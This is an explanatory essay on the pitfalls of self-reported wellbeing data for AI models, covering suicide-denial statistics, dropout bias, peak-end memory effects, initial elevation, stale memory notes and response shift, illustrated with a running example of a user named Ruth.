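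People who favour the ends of the scale have a higher loading, so their answers shift more for the same change in wellbeing. Ruth's loading is 0.4. If a colleague's is 0.8 and both have a week two points worse than the last, Ruth's expected answer falls by 0.8 and the colleague's by 1.6. An assistant comparing them would infer that the colleague's week had worsened twice as much. It could partly correct for this by comparing each person with their own usual range, but this doesn't help with a new user, and average scale use also differs between cultures.

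Social desirability bias is harder to correct, because the usual range of a person who always shades their answers upwards is also too high. People can also shade their answers out of kindness. In interviews with people who had attempted suicide, one woman explained why she had hidden her thoughts from the staff treating her: "I want them to feel like they're helping me". The same kindness may well inflate the ratings people give to an assistant they have grown fond of.

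### When people deny suicidal thoughts

An answer that successfully conceals something looks the same as an honest one. To detect the concealment, researchers need a record of a later event that the person's answer can't influence. For suicidal thoughts, they can use death records.

In the last item of the PHQ-9, patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Louzon, Bossarte and colleagues (2016), in *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide*, matched one year of answers from 391,492 patients of the US veterans' health service with the national register of deaths. Over a follow-up averaging about a year and a half, 310 of the patients died by suicide.

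| Most recent answer | Patients | Deaths by suicide | Deaths per 100,000 patients | Deaths within 30 days of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 343,635 | 222 | 65 | 19 |
| Several days | 30,570 | 49 | 160 | 6 |
| More than half the days | 8,698 | 17 | 195 | 2 |
| Nearly every day | 8,589 | 22 | 256 | 4 |

Patients who reported such thoughts nearly every day died by suicide at about four times the rate of those who reported none. But 40 times as many patients reported none, so 72% of the deaths were in that group.

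*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in a pooled analysis of 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. The figure was nearly 80% in non-psychiatric settings such as primary care, prisons and the military. Results from individual studies ranged from 3% to 100%, so the pooled numbers are rough.

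These estimates still give an idea of how much a denial should reassure. In non-psychiatric settings, the sensitivity was 22% and the specificity 96%. If a person expresses no suicidal thoughts, the estimated odds of later suicide are therefore (1 − 0.22) / 0.96, or 0.81, times what they were before the question. Those odds were already very low, but the denial lowers them by only about a fifth.

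Some of these people may have answered truthfully. Many of the studies followed people for years, and McHugh and colleagues think it likely that those who died without having expressed suicidal thoughts developed them later. In the veterans' study, only 19 of the 222 patients who had answered "not at all" died within 30 days. But those 19 made up 61% of the 31 patients who died within 30 days of answering. The psychologist Joseph Obegi reviewed 22 studies and found that roughly half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month beforehand, according to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Some of these denials could also have been true when people made them, but that explains fewer cases when the gap is only a week or a month.

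*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* reports interviews with patients of a Washington State health system who had attempted suicide within 60 days after answering "not at all" to a question about suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. Researchers found 42 such patients in the system's records, and 26 agreed to be interviewed. Many said that they had not been having suicidal thoughts when they answered, though some of these had answered only for how they felt in the doctor's office. Others had hidden their thoughts because they were ashamed, or were afraid that staff would overreact, tell other people or put them in hospital. The study can't show how common each reason is among people who die by suicide, since it could only interview survivors, but it does show that true and false denials both occur and lead to the same score.

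The wording of a question can also produce a denial. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* describes 332 people who said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When shown a list of more specific thoughts, 46 of them (14%) chose one about killing themselves, and another 38% chose a milder one, such as wishing they were dead or could disappear. Most of the other participants had reported a history of suicidal thoughts, so these figures are probably higher than in the general public. The people who chose one of these thoughts may just have had a stricter idea of what "seriously" means, and may not have been concealing anything.

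An empty medical record can mean that nobody asked. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* (Hansson, Johnsson and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of all 114 people under 25 who died by suicide in Sweden in 2015. About 90% had seen a health service in their last two years, and 56% in their last month. Staff had noted a death wish, suicidal thoughts or plans in a third of cases, and plans in 13%. But *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* found that, in Swedish hospital care for physical conditions, most of the patients who saw a doctor in their last month had no suicide risk assessment on record. An assistant's memory is ambiguous in the same way. If it contains nothing about Ruth's mood, she may have been fine, she may have kept quiet, or the subject may never have come up.

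### Telling a machine instead

People sometimes tell software thoughts they conceal from everyone around them. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst. In the autumn of 2024 she was living with her parents in Ithaca, New York, looking for work, sleeping badly and seeing a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says that the family, Sophie's best friend and the therapist had not known how bad things were.

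Months later the friend asked to see her laptop, and they found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Much of it was about recipes, job applications and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to have ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it she was having suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of the US crisis line, 988, but nobody knows whether she called.

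Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to people, and that without it she might be alive. Nobody can test that, because without the chatbot Rottenberg might have told her therapist or no one. A psychologist who read the log for NPR thought that ChatGPT had missed the chance to explore why she didn't want to tell her therapist. However well ChatGPT responded, Rottenberg revealed distress to it that a questionnaire in the therapist's office might well have missed. A researcher who tested a model on her conversations against the therapist's view would have counted a correct warning as a false alarm.

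She was not the only person to use ChatGPT in this way. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Many people therefore disclose such thoughts to a chatbot, but we can't tell from this figure whether they disclose more to it than to a person, because it leaves out everyone who conceals their thoughts from ChatGPT too.

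In one study in Obegi's review, nearly 60% of the people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Shame and fear of being sent to hospital probably explain part of the gap, but suicidal thoughts can also come and go within a day. In addition, the comparison includes only people who had said yes on the app. If answers vary between occasions, some of those people will say no the second time, even if they are equally frank both times. A fair comparison must also count the people who said no on the app and yes on the telephone.

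In *Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, seven pilots reported recent suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 questionnaire, in a diagnostic interview, or both. Two did so in both, four only on the questionnaire and one only in the interview. The questionnaire picked up more, but with numbers this small, a split at least as lopsided as four to one would occur by chance more than a third of the time if the two methods were equally good at detecting such thoughts. The questionnaire and interview also asked different questions.

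In a larger survey, *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 719 of 14,322 people reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 48% of those 719 had not disclosed them before. So a form can reach people who have kept silent, but another 298 people chose the option not to answer the question. The true rate among all respondents would be 4.9% if none of those 298 had had suicidal thoughts and 7.0% if all of them had.

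None of these studies involved a chatbot. Some experiments comparing computers with human interviewers or paper forms found that people were franker with a computer, while others found no difference. It seems safe to conclude only that some people will tell software what they won't tell a person, not that any particular user will.

What people disclose may also depend on what they think the software will do with the information. The patients in the Washington interviews feared consequences, and a chatbot can impose fewer of them than a clinician can, though this may be changing. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets a user name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify after trained staff have reviewed a worrying conversation. The feature could save lives, but it could also give some users the same reason to keep quiet that they had with their doctors. The suicide researcher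 Holly Wilcox also points out that anyone can open a second account with no contact attached.

### Answers that never arrive

Ruth can also just ignore the Friday question. How much harm this does depends on why, and statisticians distinguish three cases:

- An answer is missing completely at random if the reason has nothing to do with her or her week, for example because the app crashed.
- It is missing at random if the reason depends only on things the assistant has on record. If Ruth skips check-ins during exam season, and her weeks are no worse than those of other teachers in exam season who do answer, the assistant can use their answers to fill the gap.
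- It is missing not at random if it depends on the answer she would have given, even after taking account of everything on record. She might ignore the question because the week was awful and she doesn't want to think about it.

The names are confusing, since data that are "missing at random" can have quite systematic gaps. An assistant can't rule out that answers are "missing not at random" using the data it already has, because the evidence would be in the answers it didn't get.

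Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 500 are happy and always answer 4, and 500 are unhappy and always answer 2. Their wellbeing never changes. Each month, of the users still answering, 10% of the happy ones and 40% of the unhappy ones stop.

| Month | Happy users answering | Unhappy users answering | Average answer | Average of all 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
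| 2 | 450 | 300 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 405 | 180 | 3.38 | 3.00 |

The company's chart shows wellbeing rising by nearly 0.4 points in two months. The average answer would rise even if the app were doing harm. If every user's wellbeing fell by 0.1 points a month, the average answer in month 3 would be 3.18, still higher than at the start, even though the true average would have fallen to 2.80.

Dropout on this scale is realistic. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 2020) combined eight smartphone studies from 2014 to 2019, with 109,914 participants. The median participant stayed for 5.5 days and completed tasks on only two of them. In two of the studies, participants referred by a clinician stayed for a median of 44 days, compared with 4 days for those who signed up by themselves. Even in online therapy, where people have more reason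 to stay, 36% of 6,701 patients in routine care had no score at the end of treatment, as Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021) report in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*.

It is less clear that unhappy people are more likely to drop out. Pratap and colleagues found that participants who had the illness under study stayed longer than healthy controls, a median of 13 days versus 6, presumably because the study mattered more to them. Among people with depression, the pattern seems to reverse. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* followed 614 people for up to two years, and the least engaged group scored 4 points higher on the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts.

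The most detailed evidence comes from Brighten, a pair of American trials of smartphone apps for depression. In *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025) analysed who kept answering its questionnaires over 12 weeks. About half of the 2,201 participants never completed one after the first day. They had started out slightly more depressed, with an average PHQ-9 score of 14.4, against 13.9 for those who continued. Among those who continued, people whose score had fallen by at least 5 points by their last questionnaire kept filling in the PHQ-9 for a median of 70 days, compared with 49 days for the others. Hamitouche and colleagues warn that studies of such apps may therefore overestimate how much people improve.

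The warning is reasonable, but in this comparison leaving early itself makes a person more likely to count as a non-improver. Someone who leaves after two weeks has had only two weeks to improve by 5 points. Hamitouche and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have recovered later. People can also leave because they feel better. *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies* cites a small survey in which 22% of those who dropped out of online therapy gave improvement as the reason and only 3% said the therapy wasn't helping. Where improvement is the main reason for leaving, the remaining answers understate how much people improved.

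Studies of single missed prompts also have mixed results. *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* cites a study of 261 people in which bad mood and stress made a person less likely to answer the next prompt. Among therapy outpatients in Germany, who answered 85% of prompts on average, earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict missed prompts (*Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*). Overall, the effects in this literature are small and inconsistent, and *Never miss a beep* suggests that limited methods may be part of the reason. Both the 261-person study and the outpatient study also have to use a person's last recorded answer as a stand-in for how they felt when they missed a prompt, so someone whose mood collapsed after a calm answer would still be counted as calm.

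An analyst can remove some of the distortion by looking only at people who answered at both the start and the end. In the example, the 585 users still answering in month 3 also averaged 3.38 in month 1, so the apparent rise disappears. This works because the users in the example never change. Suppose instead that all 1,000 start at 3, then half rise to 4 and half fall to 2. If 10% of those who rose and 40% of those who fell then stop answering, the 750 who remain will show an average gain of 0.2 points, although the average for all 1,000 hasn't changed. If the pattern in Brighten reflects a real tendency for people who aren't improving to leave, it would produce this error.

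Without assumptions about the people who left, the data only place the average within a wide range. In month 3 of the first example, 415 of the 1,000 users are silent. The average for all 1,000 would be 2.4 if the silent users had all answered 1, and 4.1 if they had all answered 5. The company can't tell from the answers alone whether its users are doing better or worse than at the start.

Other data can narrow this down. In the two-year study, 45% of the people who stopped filling in surveys after eight weeks went on sharing Fitbit data for an average of 42 weeks. That data could show whether they began to sleep worse, though sleep and step counts are a poor substitute for asking how someone feels. Conversations could provide similar evidence, but only about people who still open the app. Ruth, for example, might ignore the Friday question and still ask for help with lesson plans.

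## Momentary feelings, remembered feelings and change over time

Even if Ruth answers attentively and honestly, she can give three different answers on the same evening to "How are you?", "How was your week?" and "How is your life?" She can answer the first by noticing how she feels. For the second, she has to remember several days and sum them up. The third covers too much to recall, so she has to rely on something else, such as her general view of herself.

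*Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* summarises a model of self-report that the psychologists Robinson and Clore built on this difference. They separate reports on the present moment, on a short period such as a day, and on a week or more, and argue that people use different knowledge for each. According to *Memorable meals*, people reconstruct a past feeling from what they remember of the event and from general knowledge. On Friday evening Ruth can recall that a parent shouted at her and work out that she must have been upset. If someone asks about the whole autumn term, she remembers few such details and relies on beliefs like "I'm a cheerful person" or "November is always grim", so her answer may describe her self-image better than how she felt that term.

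Momentary and remembered ratings still overlap a good deal. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* (2025) cites a study of students on holiday whose average momentary ratings correlated at 0.53 to 0.70 with the ratings they gave days or weeks afterwards.

### Does passing mood colour life judgements?

People might also judge their lives by how they happen to feel when someone asks. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports two experiments. In the first, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail. In the second, the researchers interviewed 84 other people on sunny or rainy days. People in a good mood reported greater satisfaction with their lives as a whole. The effect of a bad mood disappeared when the researchers led people to attribute it to something irrelevant, such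 as the weather.

Later studies disagree. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of mood nine times and found it small and inconsistent. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* points out that life judgements are fairly stable over time, which would be odd if people made them up from whatever was on their minds. The original studies had small samples, so their large effects probably overstate the influence of mood. An assistant that asks Ruth about her life on a terrible evening should still ask again on another day before drawing conclusions.

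### The worst moment and the last one

In the best-known study of remembered feelings, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about a degree, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it added 30 seconds of discomfort to the same 60 seconds of pain.

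Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense and final moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Both trials had about the same worst moment, but the longer one ended better. Consistent with this explanation, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. The students were right on average about which trial had lasted longer, but their judgments of duration had little to do with their choice. In an earlier study of colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes, duration had no significant effect on how patients later rated the procedure.

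Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results and found an average correlation of 0.58 between people's later evaluations of an experience and the average of its peak and end. The effect of duration on evaluations was close to zero, but the plain average of all the moments predicted them about as well as the peak-and-end average did. The two averages are often similar, so a high correlation with one doesn't show which one people use.

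For ordinary days, the plain average seems to do better. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, asked more than 2,400 people in the United States, France and Denmark to rate their feelings in each episode of the previous day. The average, weighted by how long each episode lasted, best predicted how they rated the day. Endings made no difference, though an awful moment carried extra weight. The events of a day are only loosely related, and most are much milder than a colonoscopy. Delay also matters. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites research in which peaks and ends lost their influence on people's evaluations somewhere between three and seven weeks later, as people came to rely on general knowledge instead.

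People also differ in how closely their remembered feelings match what they reported at the time. Leertouwer, Schuurman and Vermunt (2022), in *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People's Experiences?*, reanalysed data from students who had rated their feelings three times a day for two weeks and then rated the fortnight as a whole. On a five-point scale, the students remembered their negative feelings as 0.4 points stronger, on average, than they had rated them at the time. For positive feelings, the average difference was almost zero because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Of the 91 students analysed, 56 gave an overall rating consistent with their own average for negative feelings, and 46 did so for positive feelings. Among the 12 most extreme mismatches, the peak-and-end rule came much closer to the overall rating than the average did in only three. The comparison is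 imperfect because students rated "negative emotions" in general during the two weeks but ten specific ones in the final questionnaire.

### One week, two summaries

Suppose Ruth rates each day of a week from 0 to 10. She gives 7 every day from Monday to Friday, 2 on Saturday, when her mother goes into hospital, and 3 on Sunday. The average of all seven ratings is about 5.7, while the average of the lowest and last ratings is 2.5.

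To estimate how much of the week was good, for example to compare it with weeks under Ruth's old timetable, the assistant should use the mean, 5.7, because it counts every day equally. The 2.5 might be a better guide to how Ruth will describe the week to a friend, although Miron-Shatz's results suggest giving the mean some weight there too.

Neither figure is much use for deciding how to answer her on Sunday night. For that, the assistant needs her last two ratings and the five-point drop before them. If she had given the same ratings in reverse order, starting with 3 and 2 and ending with five 7s, the mean would still be 5.7, but she would have had five good days since the bad ones. Her Friday check-in would not help either, because it came the day before the drop.

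Each of these daily ratings is also a summary from memory. To find out how Ruth felt during Saturday, someone would have had to ask her at the time.

### Experience sampling

Psychologists do this with a method called experience sampling, or ecological momentary assessment. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher writes a few short items about the present, such as "I feel cheerful" or "I feel anxious".
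2. A phone prompts the person several times a day, often at times they can't predict, so that they don't arrange their day around the questions.
3. The person answers within a few minutes, about that moment only.
4. The researcher averages the items at each prompt, and then the prompts within each day.
5. The researcher compares each day with the person's other days, or the person's overall average with other people's.

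In *The relationship between daily positive future thinking and past-week suicidal ideation*, young people received ten prompts a day and had 15 minutes to answer each. They rated five positive and four negative feelings from 1 to 7, in a questionnaire of up to 57 items.

The answers depend much less on memory, but the method is demanding. At ten prompts a day, Ruth would face 70 interruptions in a week, many of them while she was teaching. If she answered only at home, the average would reflect only her evenings. In the data Leertouwer and colleagues used, 21% of the students answered fewer than 65% of their prompts, even though they had to reach that threshold to earn a reward. The Day Reconstruction Method, which Miron-Shatz used, takes less effort because people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one in a single sitting, but their answers then depend more on memory. Repeated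 prompts can also change the answers. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) warns that people may interpret the same question differently as they keep answering it.

### The first answer in a series

People often report more distress the first time they answer a set of questions than they do later, a pattern known as initial elevation. When researchers follow the same people over time, this pattern is hard to distinguish from real improvement. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, addressed this problem by randomly assigning people to start on different days.

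In one experiment, most of the law graduates kept a diary for 44 days around their bar exam. A small group gave their first report on the last of those days, a week after the exam, when most of them were on holiday. They still reported more anxiety than the graduates who had kept the diary throughout, by 0.84 standard deviations in the morning and 0.58 in the evening. The two groups showed no such difference in how lively they felt.

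A first answer can therefore exaggerate a later improvement. In another of the experiments, students' morning anxiety fell by 1.00 standard deviation from the day before an exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues estimate that the drop would have appeared to be 1.56 standard deviations if the students had first reported their anxiety on the day before the exam.

*Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller effects in three online experiments with 5,285 people. In one, people answering the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire for the first time averaged 9.17, while those who had also answered it two weeks earlier averaged 8.47. An app that gave everyone the questionnaire twice could therefore show a 0.7-point improvement even if nobody felt better. Anvari and colleagues also tested whether taking part in a study calms people down. Two groups answered the anxiety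 questions for the first time on the same day, but one group had done a different survey the day before. The groups scored about the same, so a general calming effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The evidence for initial elevation bias is mixed. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) analysed seven experience-sampling studies and found little evidence that people's first reports are consistently higher than later ones. Anvari and colleagues object that these comparisons followed the same people over time, so real changes could have masked the effect. Studies with random start dates have a stronger design and suggest some elevation in early reports of negative feelings, but its size varies too much between studies for a standard correction to be safe. An assistant could ask the question a few times before treating any answer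 as the baseline. The training data for the Ash model may also be affected by this bias, because Tieleman and colleagues used questionnaires that people had completed before their first conversation.

### Ranking people and following one person

Between-person accuracy is how well an estimate distinguishes people who are generally doing well from those who are generally doing badly, and within-person accuracy is how well it follows one person's ups and downs. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how much the two can differ.

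| Person | True level, week 1 | True level, week 2 | Estimate, week 1 | Estimate, week 2 | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| Omar | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Lena | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Karl | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The estimates rank the four people correctly in both weeks and are never off by more than one point. Within each week, they correlate at 0.94 with the true levels. But they get the direction of every change from week 1 to week 2 wrong. If the assistant used them to decide whom to check on in week 2, it would pick Omar and Karl, who are both feeling better, and pass over Ruth and Lena.

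Pooling everyone's data hides the problem, since all eight pairs of scores still correlate at 0.93. In *Who We Are, Where We Are*, Soni, Nilsson and colleagues (2026) predicted how annotators had rated the wellbeing expressed in individual social media posts. Predictions from one set of language-based features correlated with the ratings at 0.63. But the analysis pooled posts from 30 users, so much of that correlation could have come from the model learning which users were generally unhappy.

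Psychologists can test remembered feelings by checking whether a person's later ratings separate their good days from their bad ones. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* cites a study that did this and found a within-person correlation of 0.63 for positive feelings, so the later ratings followed people's ups and downs fairly well. Researchers who study change may also report two reliabilities for the same scale. In *Examining the impact of total sleep duration on daily affect* (2026), a morning measure of positive mood had a reliability of 0.98 for differences between people and 0.89 for changes within a person.

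Tieleman and colleagues tested the Ash model only on differences between people, using one questionnaire score per user. Its average error of about 4 points is close to the five-point change that clinicians usually consider meaningful, but its error in measuring change could be smaller or larger. If the model overestimated Ruth's score by 4 points every month, the errors would cancel and its estimates of her changes would be exactly right. If its errors were unrelated from month to month, the typical error in an estimated change would be about √2 × 4, or 5.7 points. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require giving the same users the questionnaire repeatedly. Tieleman and colleagues accept that the model needs this kind of test before anyone uses it to send alerts about people getting worse.

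### When a stored memory outlives the state

Suppose that on Saturday night Ruth tells her assistant about the hospital, and it saves the note "user is stressed". The note is accurate that night. In January, after her mother has recovered, the note is unchanged, and the assistant reads it as current, treating a momentary state as a trait. When Ruth asks for help planning a school play, the assistant might then suggest that she take on less.

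Notes like this are especially likely to go out of date because people tend to mention stress when it is unusually bad, and on average they will be closer to their usual level by the next conversation. They also rarely open a chat to say they feel normal again, so the assistant may receive nothing that would correct the note.

A simple model shows how quickly such a note should lose its influence. If a departure from Ruth's usual level shrinks by the same proportion each week, the best guess after k weeks is:

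usual level + ρᵏ × (recorded level − usual level)

Here ρ is the correlation between her departures from her usual level in one week and the next. If her usual level is 7, the recorded level is 2 and ρ is 0.5, the best guess is 4.5 after one week and 6.7 after four, by which time the note barely affects the estimate. The right value of ρ depends on what caused the departure. The effects of a bad night's sleep may be gone by the weekend, whereas caring for a parent with dementia can go on for years.

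This makes the date and the circumstances the most useful parts of the record. Soni and colleagues describe mental health as a process that depends on both the person and the situation, and "user is stressed" leaves out the situation. "On Saturday 14 November, Ruth wrote that she was frightened because her mother had gone into hospital" is only slightly longer. With that note, an assistant in January could see that two months had passed and ask how her mother was, or just help with the play. The date and circumstances matter much less for "user is a schoolteacher", which will probably still be true next year.

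## Response shift: when the person's own standard changes

A dated note keeps an assistant from treating an old rating as current, but it doesn't show whether Ruth still means the same thing by a 4. Suppose she taps 4 most Fridays in September and in March. In between, her mother has been seriously ill and recovered. A week Ruth would once have called ordinary may now seem very good, so her ratings could stay level even if her weeks got worse.

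Psychologists call this response shift, a change in the standards, priorities or meanings a person uses to rate themselves. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an effect that occurs whenever the change in someone's scores is not fully explained by a change in the construct being measured. When the assistant compares Ruth's ratings from September and March, her habit of rating generously cancels out only if it stayed the same between them.

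Response shift has three forms:

- Recalibration is a change in what the points on the scale stand for. A man with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. Then he has a kidney stone, finds out how bad pain can get, and rates the same back pain as 3.
- Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of the construct matters. Ruth used to judge her weeks mostly by how her lessons went, and since her mother's illness she judges them mostly by how her family is. A week of chaotic lessons and a cheerful Sunday lunch goes from a 2 to a 4.
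- Reconceptualization is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. Someone who thought of mental health as worry and sadness may, after a period of depression, also count exhaustion, which they used to think of as physical.

Vanier and colleagues trace the idea to two sources. In 1976 Golembiewski, who studied change in organisations, pointed out that people may recalibrate a scale or redefine what it measures between surveys. Three years later, Howard and colleagues coined the term "response shift" to explain a result from education research. After a programme designed to make people less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that the participants had learned to recognise dogmatism and were now judging themselves more strictly.

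In 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz combined the two lines of work into the three forms above and applied them to health. Doctors had been puzzled that patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes reported a stable or improving quality of life. Sprangers and Schwartz proposed that a change in health sets off processes such as coping and comparison with other patients, which may alter how patients rate their lives.

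### A high rating after a disabling accident

A man who loses the use of his legs in a car crash might rate his quality of life as 3 out of 10 a month later and 7 two years later. His circumstances may have improved, because his pain has eased and he has found a job he likes. Or they may be no better, but he has adapted to them. He has new friends and interests, thinks less about what he can't do, and really feels better. In both cases his quality of life has risen and the 7 is accurate.

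If the man has only recalibrated, he feels much as he did when he answered 3. He now rates the same feeling 7 because months on a ward with people in a worse state have changed his idea of a bad life. He may still need as much help as ever, whereas he may need none if he has adapted.

Faulty memory can't explain the rise from 3 to 7, because he gave each rating at the time. But if someone asks him to look back, he might remember the first month as better or worse than it was, and so misjudge how far he has come, even if his current rating is accurate.

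These explanations can all be partly true of the same man, and Vanier and colleagues treat adaptation as one possible cause of response shift. The evidence on accidents also supports complete recovery less than many people think. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, point out that a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues is often misquoted. The accident victims rated themselves as significantly less happy than the comparison group, though still above the middle of the scale. They also rated their lives before the accident as happier than the comparison group rated theirs, which could be recalibration, nostalgia or both. Later research found partial recovery, and also that people with spinal cord injuries used a quality-of-life scale quite differently over the five years after the injury.

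### The then-test

Howard and colleagues proposed the then-test, a simple way to measure recalibration. After the second rating, the researcher asks the person to rate the first period again.

Suppose Ruth rates a week in September as 4 on the Friday check-in. Over the winter she gets treatment for a sleep problem she hadn't known she had. In March she rates her week as 5. The assistant asks how she would now rate that week in September, and she says 2, because she realises how exhausted she was.

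- Observed change: 5 − 4 = +1
- Adjusted change: 5 − 2 = +3
- Recalibration: 2 − 4 = −2

The observed change is the sum of the other two. Ruth's week improved by three points as she now sees it, but her standard became two points stricter, so her ratings rose by only one. The three-point figure is meant to exclude the change in standard, because Ruth gave the 5 and the 2 in the same sitting, presumably by the same standard. (Some researchers subtract in the opposite order and would record the recalibration as +2.)

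But the then-test replaces one problem with another, because Ruth's re-rating of 2 depends on memory. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) lists several other explanations for a gap between the first rating and the re-rating. Ruth may simply misremember September. She may want to believe that the effort she put into treatment was worth it, or think that the assistant hopes to hear that it was. Or she may assume that treatment makes people better and infer from how she feels now that she must have been worse before.

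*Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* distinguishes memory errors that mostly go in one direction from random errors. Random errors do less harm in a large clinical trial than in an estimate about one user.

Jakola, Solheim and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, gave the then-test to 73 Norwegian patients six months after brain tumour surgery. A nurse asked them to rate their earlier health as they now saw it, rather than try to recall and copy their old answers. On an index where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death, the 16 patients whose health had clearly worsened re-rated their starting point 0.13 lower than they had at the time, and the 14 who had clearly improved re-rated it 0.10 higher. These opposite changes cancelled out in the full group, where there appeared to be no response shift because the average re-rating was 0.77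 and the average original rating 0.78.

Jakola and colleagues conclude that response shift seems to reduce the effect of changes in health. Both the declines and the improvements are smaller when measured from the re-rated starting point. Memory could also explain the difference, because people who assume they haven't changed much will remember their past as closer to their present. Random error in the original rating would produce the same pattern. A patient who happened to answer too low before surgery would appear to have improved, and would also tend to give a higher answer when rating that period again.

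Researchers can isolate errors of memory by asking again before people's standards have had time to change. Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and two weeks later asked them where they had stood on that scale two weeks before. The remembered ratings were lower by an average of only 0.12 points, but a similar exercise in South Africa found an error of about 0.45. Memory seems less dependable over longer periods. Prati also analysed a British survey in which over 27,000 people reported, over 12 years, whether they were more or less satisfied than the year before. Their answers were often inconsistent with their yearly ratings, and features of the rating scale couldn't fully explain this.

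### Detecting shifts with a factor model

A second method needs no memory at all. It uses a questionnaire with several items, given to many people at two times, and checks whether the items still relate to the construct in the same way. It builds on the measurement equation, in which an expected answer is the intercept plus the loading times the true level. Psychologists call a set of such equations for several items a factor model. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, describe four steps:

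1. Fit a model that describes the answers adequately at both times.
2. Require every loading and intercept to be the same at both times. If the model still fits, there is no sign of response shift.
3. If it fits clearly worse, find out which loadings or intercepts have to differ.
4. Estimate how much the true level changed, with those differences allowed for.

A changed intercept indicates recalibration. For example, patients who get used to nausea during chemotherapy may report less of it even if their physical health is the same. A loading that grows or shrinks indicates reprioritization, for example if anxiety becomes more closely tied to the rest of a patient's mental health. A loading that changes from zero to nonzero, or the reverse, indicates reconceptualization, because the item has started or stopped measuring the construct. Verdam and colleagues give the example of a question about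 relations at work that starts to reflect physical health as well.

An example shows how the method separates a change of standard from a real change. An app asks its users three questions about their week, each with an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.4. Between September and March the users' average true level rises from 5 to 6, so the average answer to each question should rise from 3.0 to 3.4. Two of the averages do, but the third reaches only 3.1. In the fitted model, the third question's intercept therefore falls by 0.3, and the other two questions give the correct estimate of the real change, one unit.

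Now suppose users have become stricter on all three questions, and every intercept has fallen by 0.3. All three averages rise to 3.1. Because the items still move together, the model detects no response shift and estimates the real change at 0.25 units instead of 1. The method therefore relies on the assumption that only a minority of items shift, which may well be false for someone who has come to see their whole life differently.

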